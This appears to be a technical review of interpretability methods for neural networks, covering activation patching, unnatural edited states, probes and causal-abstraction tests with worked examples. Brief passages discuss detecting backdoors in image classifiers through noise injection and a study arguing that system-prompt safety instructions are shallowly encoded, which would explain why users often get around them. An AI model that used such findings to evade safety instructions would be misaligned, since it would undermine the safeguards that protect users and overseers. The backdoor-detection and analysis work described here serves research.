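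Some of the edits changed a model's choice between "he" and "she". Two measures of distance from natural states were used to identify which successful edits relied on a planted pathway, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46. Values below 0.5 mean that the edits relying on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger one. On a task about verb agreement, neither measure had an AUC above 0.62.

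A test of the later layers worked better. It reruns the edited pass while holding each later feed-forward neuron within the range it takes on natural inputs that give the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer largely disappears, the edit probably relied on unnatural activity. In the invented example, holding the ReLU unit at 0 would return the first score to −1. The test's AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

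Optimisation makes hidden pathways a more serious concern. On the "he" and "she" task, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes went through planted pathways of the kinds that push neurons out of range. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods, including DAS, relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement relied heavily on such activity. The low rates do not rule out pathways that keep every neuron in range, because the same criterion detected at most 2.6% of cases where a planted pathway did so.

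Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of patching a learned part of the state at a position with the effect of patching the whole state, which requires no measure of distance. Patching the whole state inserts a vector that the network has produced, yet patching only the learned part often has a larger effect. They prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so when one part has a larger effect than the whole, the remainder must push the output back. In one sentiment task, a learned direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did, which implies that the remainder would move it back by roughly twice the whole state's effect. Inserting one part without the other may therefore create a state that the network never produces. Changing only the training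 objective, from one that rewards ever larger effects to one that targets the natural effect, removed most of the excess.

Some researchers still rely on distance. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edited states in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, and lengths within about 10% of them. Pairs of natural states at the same positions differed by similar amounts, with cosines mostly between 0.997 and 1. The edits are therefore unlikely to have grossly disrupted the network, especially as similar drift at other positions did not have the same effect, but they could still have acted through a hidden pathway.

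*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses both a state's distance and its effect on the output. It labels a distant state pernicious if patching it produces at least 10% of the original difference in output, and harmless otherwise. Both edits in the invented example would therefore count as pernicious if they were distant enough to be flagged, although only one uses the hidden unit.

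### Using plateaus to test artificial states

Real states sit on activation plateaus, so a researcher can test an artificial state by perturbing it and checking whether later layers respond as they would around a real one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* did this with states built from SAE features. The simpler method took a real state and replaced each active feature with another that is active about equally often. The "structured" method also copied how closely each feature's direction aligned with the strongest feature's.

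In the first test, the researchers moved real states towards different kinds of target in 100 steps of 0.5 units. They recorded the step at which the last layer's state was changing fastest, and repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of target. The KS statistic in the table is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these steps for a given kind of target and the one for real targets, so 0 means the two are identical.

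| Target | Average step of fastest change | KS statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Real state | 41.1 | 0 |
| Structured SAE state | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Simple SAE state | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random state with matching mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The structured states nearly passed, partly because they lay closer to the starting states than the simple ones did. When each step instead covered 1% of the way to the target, the KS statistic for structured states rose to 0.22, slightly worse than the 0.19 for states made from randomly chosen features. The test also uses directions that subtract the original state, the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified in earlier work.

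The second test started from each kind of state and moved towards a random one, again 1,000 times. It recorded the size of the perturbation at which the last layer's state had moved more than 20 units. This size was largest for real states. It was about as small for structured states as for random ones, and smaller still for simple SAE states. Reconstructions of real states did have plateaus, so the SAE's approximation error was not the main cause of the difference. The recipes must therefore have left out something about how features combine in real states.

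A failure of this kind shows that artificial and real states differ in a way that affects later layers. Passing would be weaker evidence that a state is natural. The structured states came close on the first test but failed the second, and a state could pass both and still activate a hidden pathway in another context.

### Perturbations that are unnatural on purpose

An unnatural state is a problem mainly for claims about what the network does on ordinary inputs. Liu and Chen accept that such a state may not matter if the claim is only that changing a direction is enough to control behaviour. Mishra and colleagues warn against assuming that if steering can make a model misbehave, some prompt can too.

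With APEX, their noise-injection method, Ren and colleagues deliberately push an image classifier's states out of the natural distribution. They prove that, in networks with ReLU units, the final class scores have the form

scores = σn + e

where σ is the size of the noise, n depends on the noise and the weights, and e depends on the input but stays bounded however large σ becomes. Suppose one draw of noise adds 2σ to the first class and σ to the second, and e changes each score by at most 5. The first class then leads by at least σ − 10, so it wins for every image once σ exceeds 10. Repeating this with fresh noise gives a distribution of predictions that depends on the network and not on the image.

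They treat this distribution as evidence of biases that training built into the network. To test this, they used classifiers with backdoors, which behave normally until a hidden trigger in the image makes them predict a target class. Across five kinds of backdoor and three combinations of architecture and dataset, large noise made backdoored networks predict the target class almost every time, while ordinary networks' predictions remained spread over many classes. Noise added to the image also made predictions independent of the input, but did not concentrate them on the target class.

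The theorem would also apply to an untrained network, so independence from the input is not by itself evidence of bias. The evidence comes from comparing networks with and without a known backdoor. This comparison supports using large noise to detect backdoors, even if no image could produce the noisy states, because the claim is about how training changed the weights. It does not show that the network favours the target class on ordinary images.

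Ren and colleagues suggest that a backdoored network gives the target class a disproportionate share of its activation space. Predictions concentrated more strongly on the target in deeper networks, which fits this explanation. In vision transformers, however, predictions only partly collapsed onto the target and spread out again as the noise grew, so spread-out predictions are weak evidence that a transformer has no backdoor.

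## Whether the part that moved is used

A state can move a long way and stay within the natural distribution without affecting the output. Subtracting the original state from the new one shows that replacing "now" with "not" in the shop sentence moves the state at "open" by 8 units. It doesn't show that the movement carries information about the task, enough for someone to tell from the new state that the shop is closed. Even if the movement does carry this information, later layers may not use it to predict the next word.

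Suppose an 8-unit displacement has a component of 7.98 units in a direction that later layers discard and a component of 0.5 units at right angles to it, in a direction that they use. A perturbation that produced only the 0.5-unit component would have the same effect on the output, although its displacement would be 16 times smaller. A large displacement can therefore have less effect on the output than a small one.

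### Movement behind an unchanged answer

Wani and colleagues found that the models they tested often kept their answers while their internal states moved. They gave Qwen3-VL-2B multiple-choice questions about images, then shifted, cropped, resized or rotated the images, or wrote text on them. The text named an option the model had not chosen, as in "Answer is B", and changed 19.2% of the answers. Random characters in the same box changed 6.4%, and an empty box changed 4.3%, so the wording mattered more than the part of the image it covered.

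The writing also moved the final-layer state by an average cosine distance of 0.177, compared with an average of 0.228 between unrelated images. Rotation, the next most disruptive change, moved the state by about 9% of that distance between unrelated images. Wani and colleagues call this hidden instability. In their view, the answer often stays the same even though the state has moved towards regions that unrelated images usually occupy.

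The two distances are close partly because of how the researchers measured them. Both come from states averaged over the words of an answer that the model phrased freely. If the writing led the model to reply "B" where it had replied "a red car", the average state would move a lot even though the model chose the same option. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that these states vary with the generated text, and they base their conclusions about drift on other positions. At the last token before the answer, which the answer's wording cannot affect, the cosine similarity was 0.918 when the prompt listed the answer options and 0.866 when it did not.

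The average of 0.177 also includes the images whose answer changed. The standard deviation was larger than the average, so a minority of images may account for much of the average. A state could also move as far as the distance to an unrelated image without ending up near one, if it moved in a direction where no other image's state lies.

The near-match with unrelated images did not appear in Gemma-3-4B, which Wani and colleagues tested in the same way:

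| Change to the image | Average cosine distance | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.018 | 7.1% |
| Empty box | 0.020 | 8.4% |
| Sideways shift | 0.024 | 9.7% |
| Padding or cropping | 0.026 | 10.2% |
| Resizing and padding | 0.029 | 11.4% |
| Random characters | 0.034 | 12.4% |
| Text naming an answer | 0.042 | 20.3% |
| Rotation | 0.045 | 17.3% |
| Unrelated image | 0.229 | – |

Text naming an answer moved Gemma's state by 18% of the distance between unrelated images and Qwen's by 78%, but it changed about the same share of answers in both models. How far the state moves is therefore a poor guide to the effect on answers when comparing different networks, which fits Braun and colleagues' proof that networks computing the same function can have very different hidden states. Within Gemma, the kinds of change that moved the state further usually changed more answers. But at the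 bottom of the table, rotation moved the state slightly further than the text did and changed fewer answers.

A change in a model's internal state when writing is added to an image need not indicate hidden instability, because a model whose state did not change could not answer a question about what the writing says. A good model should represent the text but give the same answer as before when the question is about something else. Qwen usually did this, changing its answer in only 10.7% of cases where it had originally answered correctly and the writing named a wrong option.

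Wani and colleagues have good evidence that the models' answers are unstable. For 37.6% of the images, at least one of the changes altered the answer. Some of these changes could have altered the correct answer too, since rotating an image can affect a question about what is on the left. But in a small additional test with 100 images, blurring changed 8.0% of the answers and image compression changed 7.4%, and neither can move an object. This evidence comes from the answers alone, so measuring the internal states did not make it stronger.

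Showing that an unchanged answer is fragile requires evidence that it has become easier to overturn. Wani and colleagues define a suitable measure, the margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the chosen option and the next most likely one. If the margin shrinks as the state moves, the answer has become easier to overturn, but if the margin stays the same, the model may have represented something irrelevant to the question.

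### Movement without benefit

Researchers can also mistake movement for the cause of an improvement. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of adapting a language model to a task without changing its weights. GEPA rewrites the instruction in ordinary language. Prompt tuning places learned vectors before the input, and prefix tuning supplies learned keys and values to the attention heads in every layer. Each method was used to adapt Gemma 2 2B to label online comments with any of five categories, such as insult or threat.

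With the original instruction, the model scored 0.609 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After training on 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.660 for GEPA, 0.802 for prompt tuning and 0.812 for prefix tuning. These scores ignore the order in which the model lists the labels. When the order was enforced, the original instruction scored 0.284 and GEPA scored 0.619, so most of GEPA's gain under that rule came from better formatting.

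As a placebo, Aleksandrov and colleagues padded the original prompt to a matching length without optimising the added material for the task. This made the model's answers worse, but the padding still moved its states. The cosine similarities with the original states at layer 18 were as follows:

| Prompt | Cosine similarity | After subtracting each prompt's average state |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.961 | 0.845 |
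| GEPA | 0.902 | 0.702 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.830 | 0.473 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.497 | 0.155 |

Padding turned the states by about 16 degrees and made the score worse, while GEPA turned them further and improved it. So adding text moves the states noticeably even when it does not help, and a larger distance from the original does not consistently mean a better score. But padding turned the states less than any of the adapted prompts did, so the experiment does not show that a useless change can move them as far as a useful one.

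Padding and adaptation also looked similar in more detailed measurements of the movement. At layer 6, the average displacement accounted for 95% of the total squared displacement under padding and 96 to 98% under the adapted prompts. At layer 18, with the average subtracted, the displacements spread over about 500 effective dimensions under padding and 476 to 573 under adaptation. A researcher who measured only an adapted prompt might have taken either pattern as a sign of how the adaptation worked.

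Tests with linear probes show why movement and information need separate measurements. Probes trained on the original states predicted the labels with scores of 0.77 to 0.83 on those states, but only 0.16 to 0.73 on states from the adapted prompts. New probes trained on the adapted states scored 0.74 to 0.80, so most of the information was still there, but in a form the old probes could not decode. Padding lowered the old probes' scores in a similar way.

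The original states also contained more label information than the model's answers showed. A probe scored about 0.75 by layer 10 and nearly 0.79 by layer 18, while the model scored 0.609. Part of this gap may exist because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled examples how the dataset's annotators used the five labels. Still, the model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can extract from its states when it answers.

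### Transferring the difference between two states

Aleksandrov and colleagues then tested whether the displacement could reproduce the improvement. They averaged it over many comments and added the average to the state at the last position of the original prompt. For prefix tuning, this recovered 1.9% of the gain, and so did a random vector of the same length. The GEPA result also matched its random control, although GEPA's small gain made that comparison imprecise.

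Adding the average prefix displacement at every generated token, with the layer and size chosen to give the best result, recovered between 7 and 10% of the gain. The added vectors were at most 20% as long as the state, so a longer vector could in principle have done better. But adding the unscaled average at the last layer lowered the score below the original for all six adapted models tested.

An average unsurprisingly works badly for this task. Different comments need different labels, but adding one fixed vector pushes every comment's state in the same direction. The part of the displacement that helps with a particular comment may largely cancel out in the average.

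The researchers therefore used each comment's own displacement. Let S be the prompt they start from (the source) and T the prompt whose behaviour they want to reproduce (the target). For a comment x, they added the difference between the two states to the source state:

h_S(x) + (h_T(x) − h_S(x)) = h_T(x)

This puts the target state in place of the source state, so it is ordinary activation patching at one position. If p_S, p_T and p_patched are the next-token distributions of the source, target and patched runs, the transfer score is

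R = 1 − Σₓ KL(p_T ‖ p_patched) / Σₓ KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

The denominator measures how different the two prompts' predictions were before the patch, and the numerator measures the difference that remains after it. For example, if the total divergence falls from 0.60 to 0.05, R is 1 − 0.05/0.60, or about 0.92. A score of 0 means the patch did not bring the predictions closer overall, and a negative score means it moved them further apart.

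At block 20 in a network with blocks numbered 0 to 25, the score averaged over both directions of transfer was 0.917 between GEPA and prompt tuning and 0.832 between GEPA and prefix tuning. The patch changes only one vector, while the prompt and all the earlier states still come from the source run. The target's vector, together with the source run's remaining computation, is therefore enough to produce most of the difference in the prediction. The test does not show that the vector is necessary, because the target model might reach the same prediction another way without it.

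A high score is also easier to achieve near the end of the network. After the last block, the next-token distribution depends only on the state at the last position, so R would be exactly 1 for any two prompts, even if one were only padding. At block 20, only five blocks remain in which the other positions can influence the prediction. The score covers only the first token of the answer, and the patch inserts the whole difference between two states, including any parts that have no effect.

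Aleksandrov and colleagues transferred only the 128 SAE features that changed most between the prompts. This gave scores of 0.688 for GEPA with prompt tuning and 0.536 for GEPA with prefix tuning, so a small part of the dictionary accounts for much of the effect. The result also suggests that how much a feature changed was a somewhat useful guide to its effect in this case.

They also trained a linear map, with a constant offset, to predict each displacement at the last block from the original state alone. Applying this map at every generated token raised the score to 0.759 for prompt tuning and 0.765 for prefix tuning, which is most of the gain. A constant offset alone left both below the original model, at 0.604 and 0.543, so the correction has to depend on the comment. But the map has 5.3 million parameters and learned from the adapted models' answers. Since the original states already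 contain most of the label information, the map may have learned to extract that information without reproducing what the adapted prompts do.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts, showed similar gaps between activity and use. Prompt and prefix tuning changed which experts processed the comments much more than GEPA did, but making the unadapted model follow the adapted model's routes recovered little of the gain. By contrast, in one prompt-tuned version of Qwen3-30B, the least-used half of the experts handled only 11% of the traffic, yet the model produced no readable answers without them. When the researchers kept three of these experts and removed three others instead, the model scored 0.803, close to the intact model's 0.816.

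### Equal movement with unequal effects

Whether a movement has any effect can depend on the token position where it occurs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examines how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in an answer it has given. The prompt contains a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for the rating and a final colon, after which the model outputs its confidence rating. The paper compares interventions at the line break with the same interventions at the next token.

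In one experiment, researchers subtracted a model's average state for low-confidence answers from its average state for high-confidence answers. Adding this difference to the model's states at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. Neither edit had any effect at the next token. Yet the edits moved the states about equally at both positions, with cosine similarities to the original states of about 0.999 for a moderate edit and 0.992 to 0.995 for a stronger one.

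The displacements in this experiment were similar largely because the researchers scaled every vector to a fixed fraction of the length of the states. To avoid this problem, a second experiment replaced the words of the answer with an uninformative average, which reduced the stated confidence to its lowest level and shifted the states at both positions. The cosine similarity with the undisturbed state was again 0.999 at each position. Restoring the undisturbed state at the line break brought back part of the confidence, but restoring it at the next token brought back essentially none.

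The state at the line break might have helped only because it encoded the answer. To check this, the researchers replaced the line-break state for one question with the state from another question. When the two answers had different confidence levels, the stated confidence moved towards the other answer's level, and it moved more than when the levels matched. The question and answer in the prompt did not change, so the inserted state must have supplied information about confidence.

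Linear probes could also decode the model's confidence from its state at the next token, where the interventions had no effect. That state contained the information, but the model did not seem to use it.

Blocking attention between particular tokens helped explain the difference. In a shortened prompt, blocking the final colon's attention to the line break changed the stated confidence in about 21% of cases. Blocking its attention to either the next token or the question and answer changed it in about 10%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer had an effect in earlier layers. This suggests that information about confidence passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

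But with the full instructions, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect. More than a hundred tokens lie between the two, and the information may have passed through some of them. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, replacing the line-break state with an average also had no effect, although inserting informative states there did have one. The researchers suggest that the reasoning text contained other copies of the information. A test that removes one copy can therefore miss information that the model uses.

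### When later layers rebuild what was removed

Depth matters as well as position. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied what happens when someone merges two specialised versions of a language model by adding both sets of weight changes to the original. The perturbation here is to the weights, but the measurement is still a difference between internal states. Let h₀ be the original model's state, h_A and h_B the states with one set of changes each, and h_AB the merged model's state. The cross-term is

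I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h₀

The cross-term measures how far the merged model's state is from the state predicted by adding the separate effects of the two sets of changes. If one coordinate is 10 in the original model, 12 with the first set of changes and 13 with the second, adding the effects predicts 15. If the coordinate is 18 in the merged model, its cross-term is 3.

Many methods for diagnosing bad merges measure deviations of this kind. Zhu tested whether the cross-term affects the output by subtracting it from the state at one depth of a 28-layer Qwen model and then running the later layers. Zhu measured interference, which is how far the merged model's next-word probabilities are from those predicted by adding the two effects, relative to the total effect of merging.

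Subtracting the cross-term at depth 3 or 8 had almost no effect on interference. The later layers also have merged weights, and they regenerated the cross-term from the rest of the state. By the end of the network, it had returned to at least 99% of its original length and pointed in nearly the same direction. After a subtraction at depth 20, it returned to 84% of its original length. Only the subtractions at depths 20 and 25 clearly reduced interference.

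An early displacement can persist to the output even if the network doesn't carry it forward, because later layers can recreate it. A researcher who removes it early and sees no change in the output might therefore wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

The cross-term's direction mattered more than its length. At depth 25, subtracting the cross-term removed 56% of the interference in a merge of a coding model with a safety model, but increased interference by 8% in a merge of the coding model with a mathematics model. The cross-terms in late layers differed in length by a factor of only 2.4.

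Zhu explains such results with a short calculation. Let u be the interference in the model's output, written as a vector, and suppose that its squared length measures the total. Adding a small displacement δ to the state changes the output by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian from that state to the output. The reduction in interference is then

‖u‖² − ‖u + Jδ‖² = −2 u · Jδ − ‖Jδ‖²

The last term can only increase interference. The other term reduces it if Jδ points against u, but interference falls overall only if this reduction is larger than the last term. Suppose u is (1, 0). A displacement that changes the output by (−0.5, 0) lowers the squared interference from 1 to 0.25, while an equally large change of (0, 0.5) raises it to 1.25. Consistent with this, Zhu found that displacements of the same length as the cross-term, but at right angles to it, made interference worse.

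The cross-term influenced next-word probabilities on ordinary merges, but it did not explain why merges fail. When Zhu made the weight changes large enough to ruin the merged model's performance, removing the whole cross-term restored none of that performance. In most of these tests, removing it at the end of the network did not change the model's behaviour. Zhu concludes that the separate effects of the two sets of changes cause the damage, and that the cross-term merely accompanies it. Anyone who claims that a network uses some part of its state therefore has to say which output that part affects.

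The way a study normalises the output can also hide an effect. Placing the same coding prompts in an instruction template increased the cross-term that each layer generated by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8, but measured interference fell to about a twentieth of its previous value. Interference is measured as a fraction of the total effect of merging, and it fell mainly because the template made that total about 13 times as large, while the absolute interference did not shrink.

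### Measuring after the intervention

If the immediate displacement predicts the change in output poorly, a researcher can measure the state again after the network has responded. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-70B in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*. They found a direction that separated the model's states in repetitive text from those in varied text, then pushed the states along this direction and four perpendicular ones while the model was writing. Across 36 combinations of direction, strength and sampling temperature, the change in repetition had a correlation of only 0.199 with the immediate movement along the repetition direction, but 0.842 with the later movement.

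The later measurement is more informative about the effect, but may partly result from it. A language model reads its own output as it writes, so once its text has become repetitive, its states will resemble those it has in repetitive text. Johnson and colleagues showed that deliberate pushes along the direction change the amount of repetition. The high correlation adds little to that evidence, because the repetitive text could just as easily have caused the change in the states. Measuring the states before the model produces its next token would avoid this problem.

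### Finding changed layers and then patching them

Some studies use similarity scores to find where a network has changed, then patch those places to see whether they matter. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) applied this approach to system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message. They tested 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 20 system prompts and 100 questions. For each layer, they calculated the CKA between its states with and without the system prompt, and counted the layer as changed if this was below 0.95.

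In the 14 smaller models, prompts that gave the model a persona changed 50% of the layers on average, and prompts about formatting changed 45%. Safety instructions changed only 7%, which was not significantly more than the 5% for minimal instructions. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety instructions without acting on them deeply, and they offer this to explain why users can so often get around them.

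One experiment tested whether the layers that changed most, as measured by similarity scores, affected the output. It patched the five most changed layers, replacing their states with those from a run without the system prompt, and then did the same with the five least changed layers. The effect was measured as the change in the share of output lines that looked like code, using 10 coding questions. In 16 of the 17 models, patching the most changed layers altered this share by over 0.01 more than patching the least changed layers did.

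However, the comparison favours this result because the two interventions differ in size. Replacing a state with a very different one will usually affect the output more than replacing it with a similar one, even if the original difference had no special role. A fairer control would change the layers with low and high CKA by equal amounts. The test also counts a change in either direction, so a patch could pass by disrupting the answer instead of undoing the effect of the system prompt. We also cannot tell whether safety instructions work from how much code a model writes.

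The figures for safety instructions may also be low because CKA does not change when the same vector is added to every state. Usama and Chang cite earlier research in which a single direction controlled whether models refused a request, and CKA could easily miss a change of that kind. They also prove that, for small displacements, the drop in CKA grows with the square of the displacement, so a displacement one tenth as large lowers the score by about a hundredth as much.

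Their probes could identify the category of the system prompt at every layer, including layers where CKA had hardly changed. This result fits their conclusion that the information is present but mostly unused, but it fits equally well with the model using the information through a small but important displacement, and CKA cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Usama and Chang also compared restrictive safety instructions with a permissive one that told the model it had no restrictions. They found that the CKA scores followed almost the same pattern across layers, with a correlation of 0.997, and inferred that the instructions engage nearly identical pathways. But the scores measure only how much each layer changed, so two instructions could produce the same pattern by moving the states similar amounts in opposite directions, just as "not" and "store" could both move the shop state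 by 8 units.

### Tests that show whether a displacement is used

Return to the shop sentence, and suppose that its two versions lead to next-word predictions that differ by a KL divergence of 0.40. The researcher suspects that a particular direction encodes whether the shop is open, and finds that 3 of the 8 units lie along it. The other 7.4 units are at right angles to it. The researcher inserts different parts of the displacement into the "now" run at layer 12 and calculates how much of the gap between the predictions each one closes. The results of this invented experiment are as follows:

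| Added to the "now" state | Length | Divergence left | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Whole displacement | 8 | 0.10 | 75% |
| Random vector | 8 | 0.42 | −5% |
| Part along the suspected direction | 3 | 0.16 | 60% |
| Remaining part | 7.4 | 0.36 | 10% |

The whole displacement closes much more of the gap than a random vector of the same length, so its size alone does not explain its effect. Most of the effect comes from the shorter part, which would have seemed less important if the researcher had measured only lengths. The result would be even more convincing if they had stated in advance which part should close the gap and by how much.

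These insertions test sufficiency. To test necessity, the researcher can remove the 3-unit part from the "not" run. If the model then continues as though the shop were open, the part was necessary. If it still continues as though the shop were closed, the part may have been unnecessary, another token may hold a copy of it, or later layers may have rebuilt it. Repeating the removal at several layers and positions, and checking whether the part returns, can help distinguish these cases.

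Repeating the insertion at several layers is also useful. A displacement that closes the gap only at the last few layers may do so because little computation remains. A displacement that works at layer 12 but fails when inserted at the next token is more informative, especially if blocking later tokens from attending to the original position removes the effect. The insertion could still work through a dormant pathway, so the researcher should check that the later layers respond as they do to real sentences about closed shops.

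If none of these tests changes the next word, the researcher can change the task. The 7.4-unit remainder might encode which word came before "open", which hardly matters for continuing the sentence but would matter if the model then had to name that word. With Wani and colleagues' images, a researcher could similarly ask the model what the writing on the image says, then replace the relevant part of its state with the corresponding part from an image with different writing. If the model then reports the other text but still gives the same answers about the rest of the image, the movement caused by the writing carried information that the model can use when a question requires it.

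## What a prediction made in advance adds

In the invented shop experiment, the result would have been more convincing if the researcher had named the important part of the displacement beforehand, because the researcher could then have turned out to be wrong. Without a prediction, any measured displacement is an acceptable result. The table lists predictions the researcher could make about the shop sentence, from least to most specific.

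| Prediction | Example | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | None |
| The state stays put | Replacing "shop" with "store" leaves the part that carries the meaning where it was | That part moves further than the baseline |
| One change moves the state more than another | "Not" moves that part further than "store" does | "Store" moves it as far or further |
| The state moves in a particular direction | "Not" moves the state towards the states for closed shops | The state moves at right angles to them, or away |
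| The output becomes a particular value | With the "not" state inserted, the model continues as though the shop were closed | The model continues in any other way |

A correct prediction is stronger evidence when it is less likely to come true by luck. If two perturbations have the same effect on average, a guess about which will move the state further is right half the time. Alleman and colleagues made this kind of prediction about phrases, but they tested their predictions on many sentences, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A predicted direction is harder to match by luck because the space has hundreds of dimensions, although the researcher still has to allow for the few directions in which states vary most.

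An exact prediction about the output is most informative when many outputs are possible. If a network can answer only yes or no, a wrong hypothesis will often predict the right answer. A prediction that the internal state will not move can also appear to be confirmed when the state does move but the measure fails to detect it. CKA, for example, does not detect a shift shared by every state.

### Interchange interventions and an addition example

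*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for testing exact predictions about outputs. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, and matches each intermediate step of the algorithm to a location in the network. The researcher then checks whether changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the state at the matching location. If the effects always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but preserves the causes and effects that the algorithm describes.

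Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the sum at a certain location, and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and saves the state at that location, which should hold 9. The researcher then runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and replaces the state there with the saved one. The third digit is still 3, so the output should change from 6 to 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, but with an exact prediction of the result.

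An output of 11 would refute the hypothesis. The displacement at the chosen location would not show this, because it is calculated from the same two states whether the network then outputs 11 or 12.

A single correct answer is not enough to confirm the hypothesis either. Each digit in 4 + 5 + 6 is 3 more than the matching digit in 1 + 2 + 3, so a state that held the sum of any two digits would also give 12. Taking the state from 4 + 7 + 9 instead separates the possibilities:

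| What the network takes from the inserted state | Output with state from 4 + 5 + 6 | Output with state from 4 + 7 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| First digit | 9 | 9 |
| Second digit | 9 | 11 |
| Third digit | 9 | 12 |
| First and second digits | 12 | 14 |
| First and third digits | 12 | 15 |
| Second and third digits | 12 | 17 |
| All three digits | 15 | 20 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. With three digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. For some pairs, the algorithm predicts no change. For example, 1 + 2 and 3 + 0 both equal 3, so inserting the state from the run on 3 + 0 + 8 into the run on 1 + 2 + 3 should leave the answer at 6, however far the state moves. Inserting a state that the network ignores would also leave the answer at 6, so they pay special attention to pairs for which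 the algorithm predicts a different answer.

They also use small arithmetic networks to show what other methods miss. In one network, a unit holds the exact sum of the first two digits, and a probe reads that sum perfectly, but the output depends only on another unit, which adds all three digits.

In another network, which adds four digits, one unit holds the sum of the first two and a second unit holds the sum of the last two. For 3 + 4 + 5 + 2, both units hold 7. A method that assigns each unit a single score for its contribution to the output gives both the same score. Interchange interventions can distinguish them. Replacing the first unit's value with its value from 1 + 1 + 5 + 2 changes the answer from 14 to 9, while doing the same to the second unit leaves the answer at 14.

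### Testing an algorithm for comparing sentences

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that classify the logical relation between two sentences. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The hypothesised algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences, such as their objects, then combines the results. A BERT model trained on the task was correct on 88.5% of test questions, and an LSTM, an older type of network, on 46.3%.

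For each step of the algorithm, the researchers exchanged states between 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. They did not expect perfect agreement, so they looked for the largest set of examples in which every exchange gave the predicted answer. For almost every step, they found a sizeable set in BERT and a much smaller one in the LSTM. They could decode the relation between the two object phrases with probes at nearly all the locations tested, but interchange interventions succeeded at only a few.

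Choosing the largest set and the best location after running the exchanges gives the algorithm many chances to succeed, so this is a weaker test than the addition example. A later account of the theory, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), measures partial agreement by interchange intervention accuracy, usually the share of exchanges that give the predicted output. Researchers can also train a network to give the predicted outputs, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does.

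### Expectations written as unit tests

A software unit test specifies what one part of a program should do and checks whether it does. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, used this format to test whether image networks have concepts in the sense proposed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. They made 18 classes of simple images and gave each class an invented name, such as "dax". Each class combined a layout, a shape and a clean or fuzzy outline, so the researchers knew which concepts should make up each class.

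| Test | Expectation | Result in five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Changing a visible attribute changes the predicted class accordingly | About 98% correct on the standard images |
| Token of a type | A detector for "vertical" trained on some classes also works on others | Well above chance, even after training on one class per concept |
| Modular | Removing layout from the state leaves shape and outline detectable, but not layout | Largely passed |
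| Causal | Removing layout makes the network guess the layout but not the shape or outline | All five failed |

The last two tests required accuracy on the removed attribute to fall to chance and accuracy on the other attributes to stay above 75%, a threshold that Lovering and Pavlick call arbitrary. In the causal test, accuracy on the removed attribute stayed far above chance. Removing an attribute always moves the state, so measuring displacement would not have revealed this failure.

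A failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. The networks may have used one part of the state to name the class while the detectors read another. The removal method may also have been at fault, since it deleted only the most prominent linear direction for each concept. Deleting more directions damaged all the concepts, including those that should have survived. Lovering and Pavlick accept that another removal method might give a different result with the same networks.

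### When a prediction comes true too easily

The sum is at a known location in the addition example, but in a real network it may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often exchange the values of learned coordinates instead of individual neurons, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). An alignment map is the reversible function that rewrites the state in these coordinates, and in DAS it is usually a rotation.

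Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes meaningless if the map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly:

- The number of inputs is countable.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
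- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose a network adds three digits in one step and never computes the sum of the first two. Because every input has its own state, the exchanged coordinates can identify the input 4 + 5 + 6, and the remaining coordinates can identify 1 + 2 + 3. A flexible enough map can turn this combination into a state that makes the network output 12, which is 4 + 5 + 3. The map then does the addition that the researcher attributes to the network.

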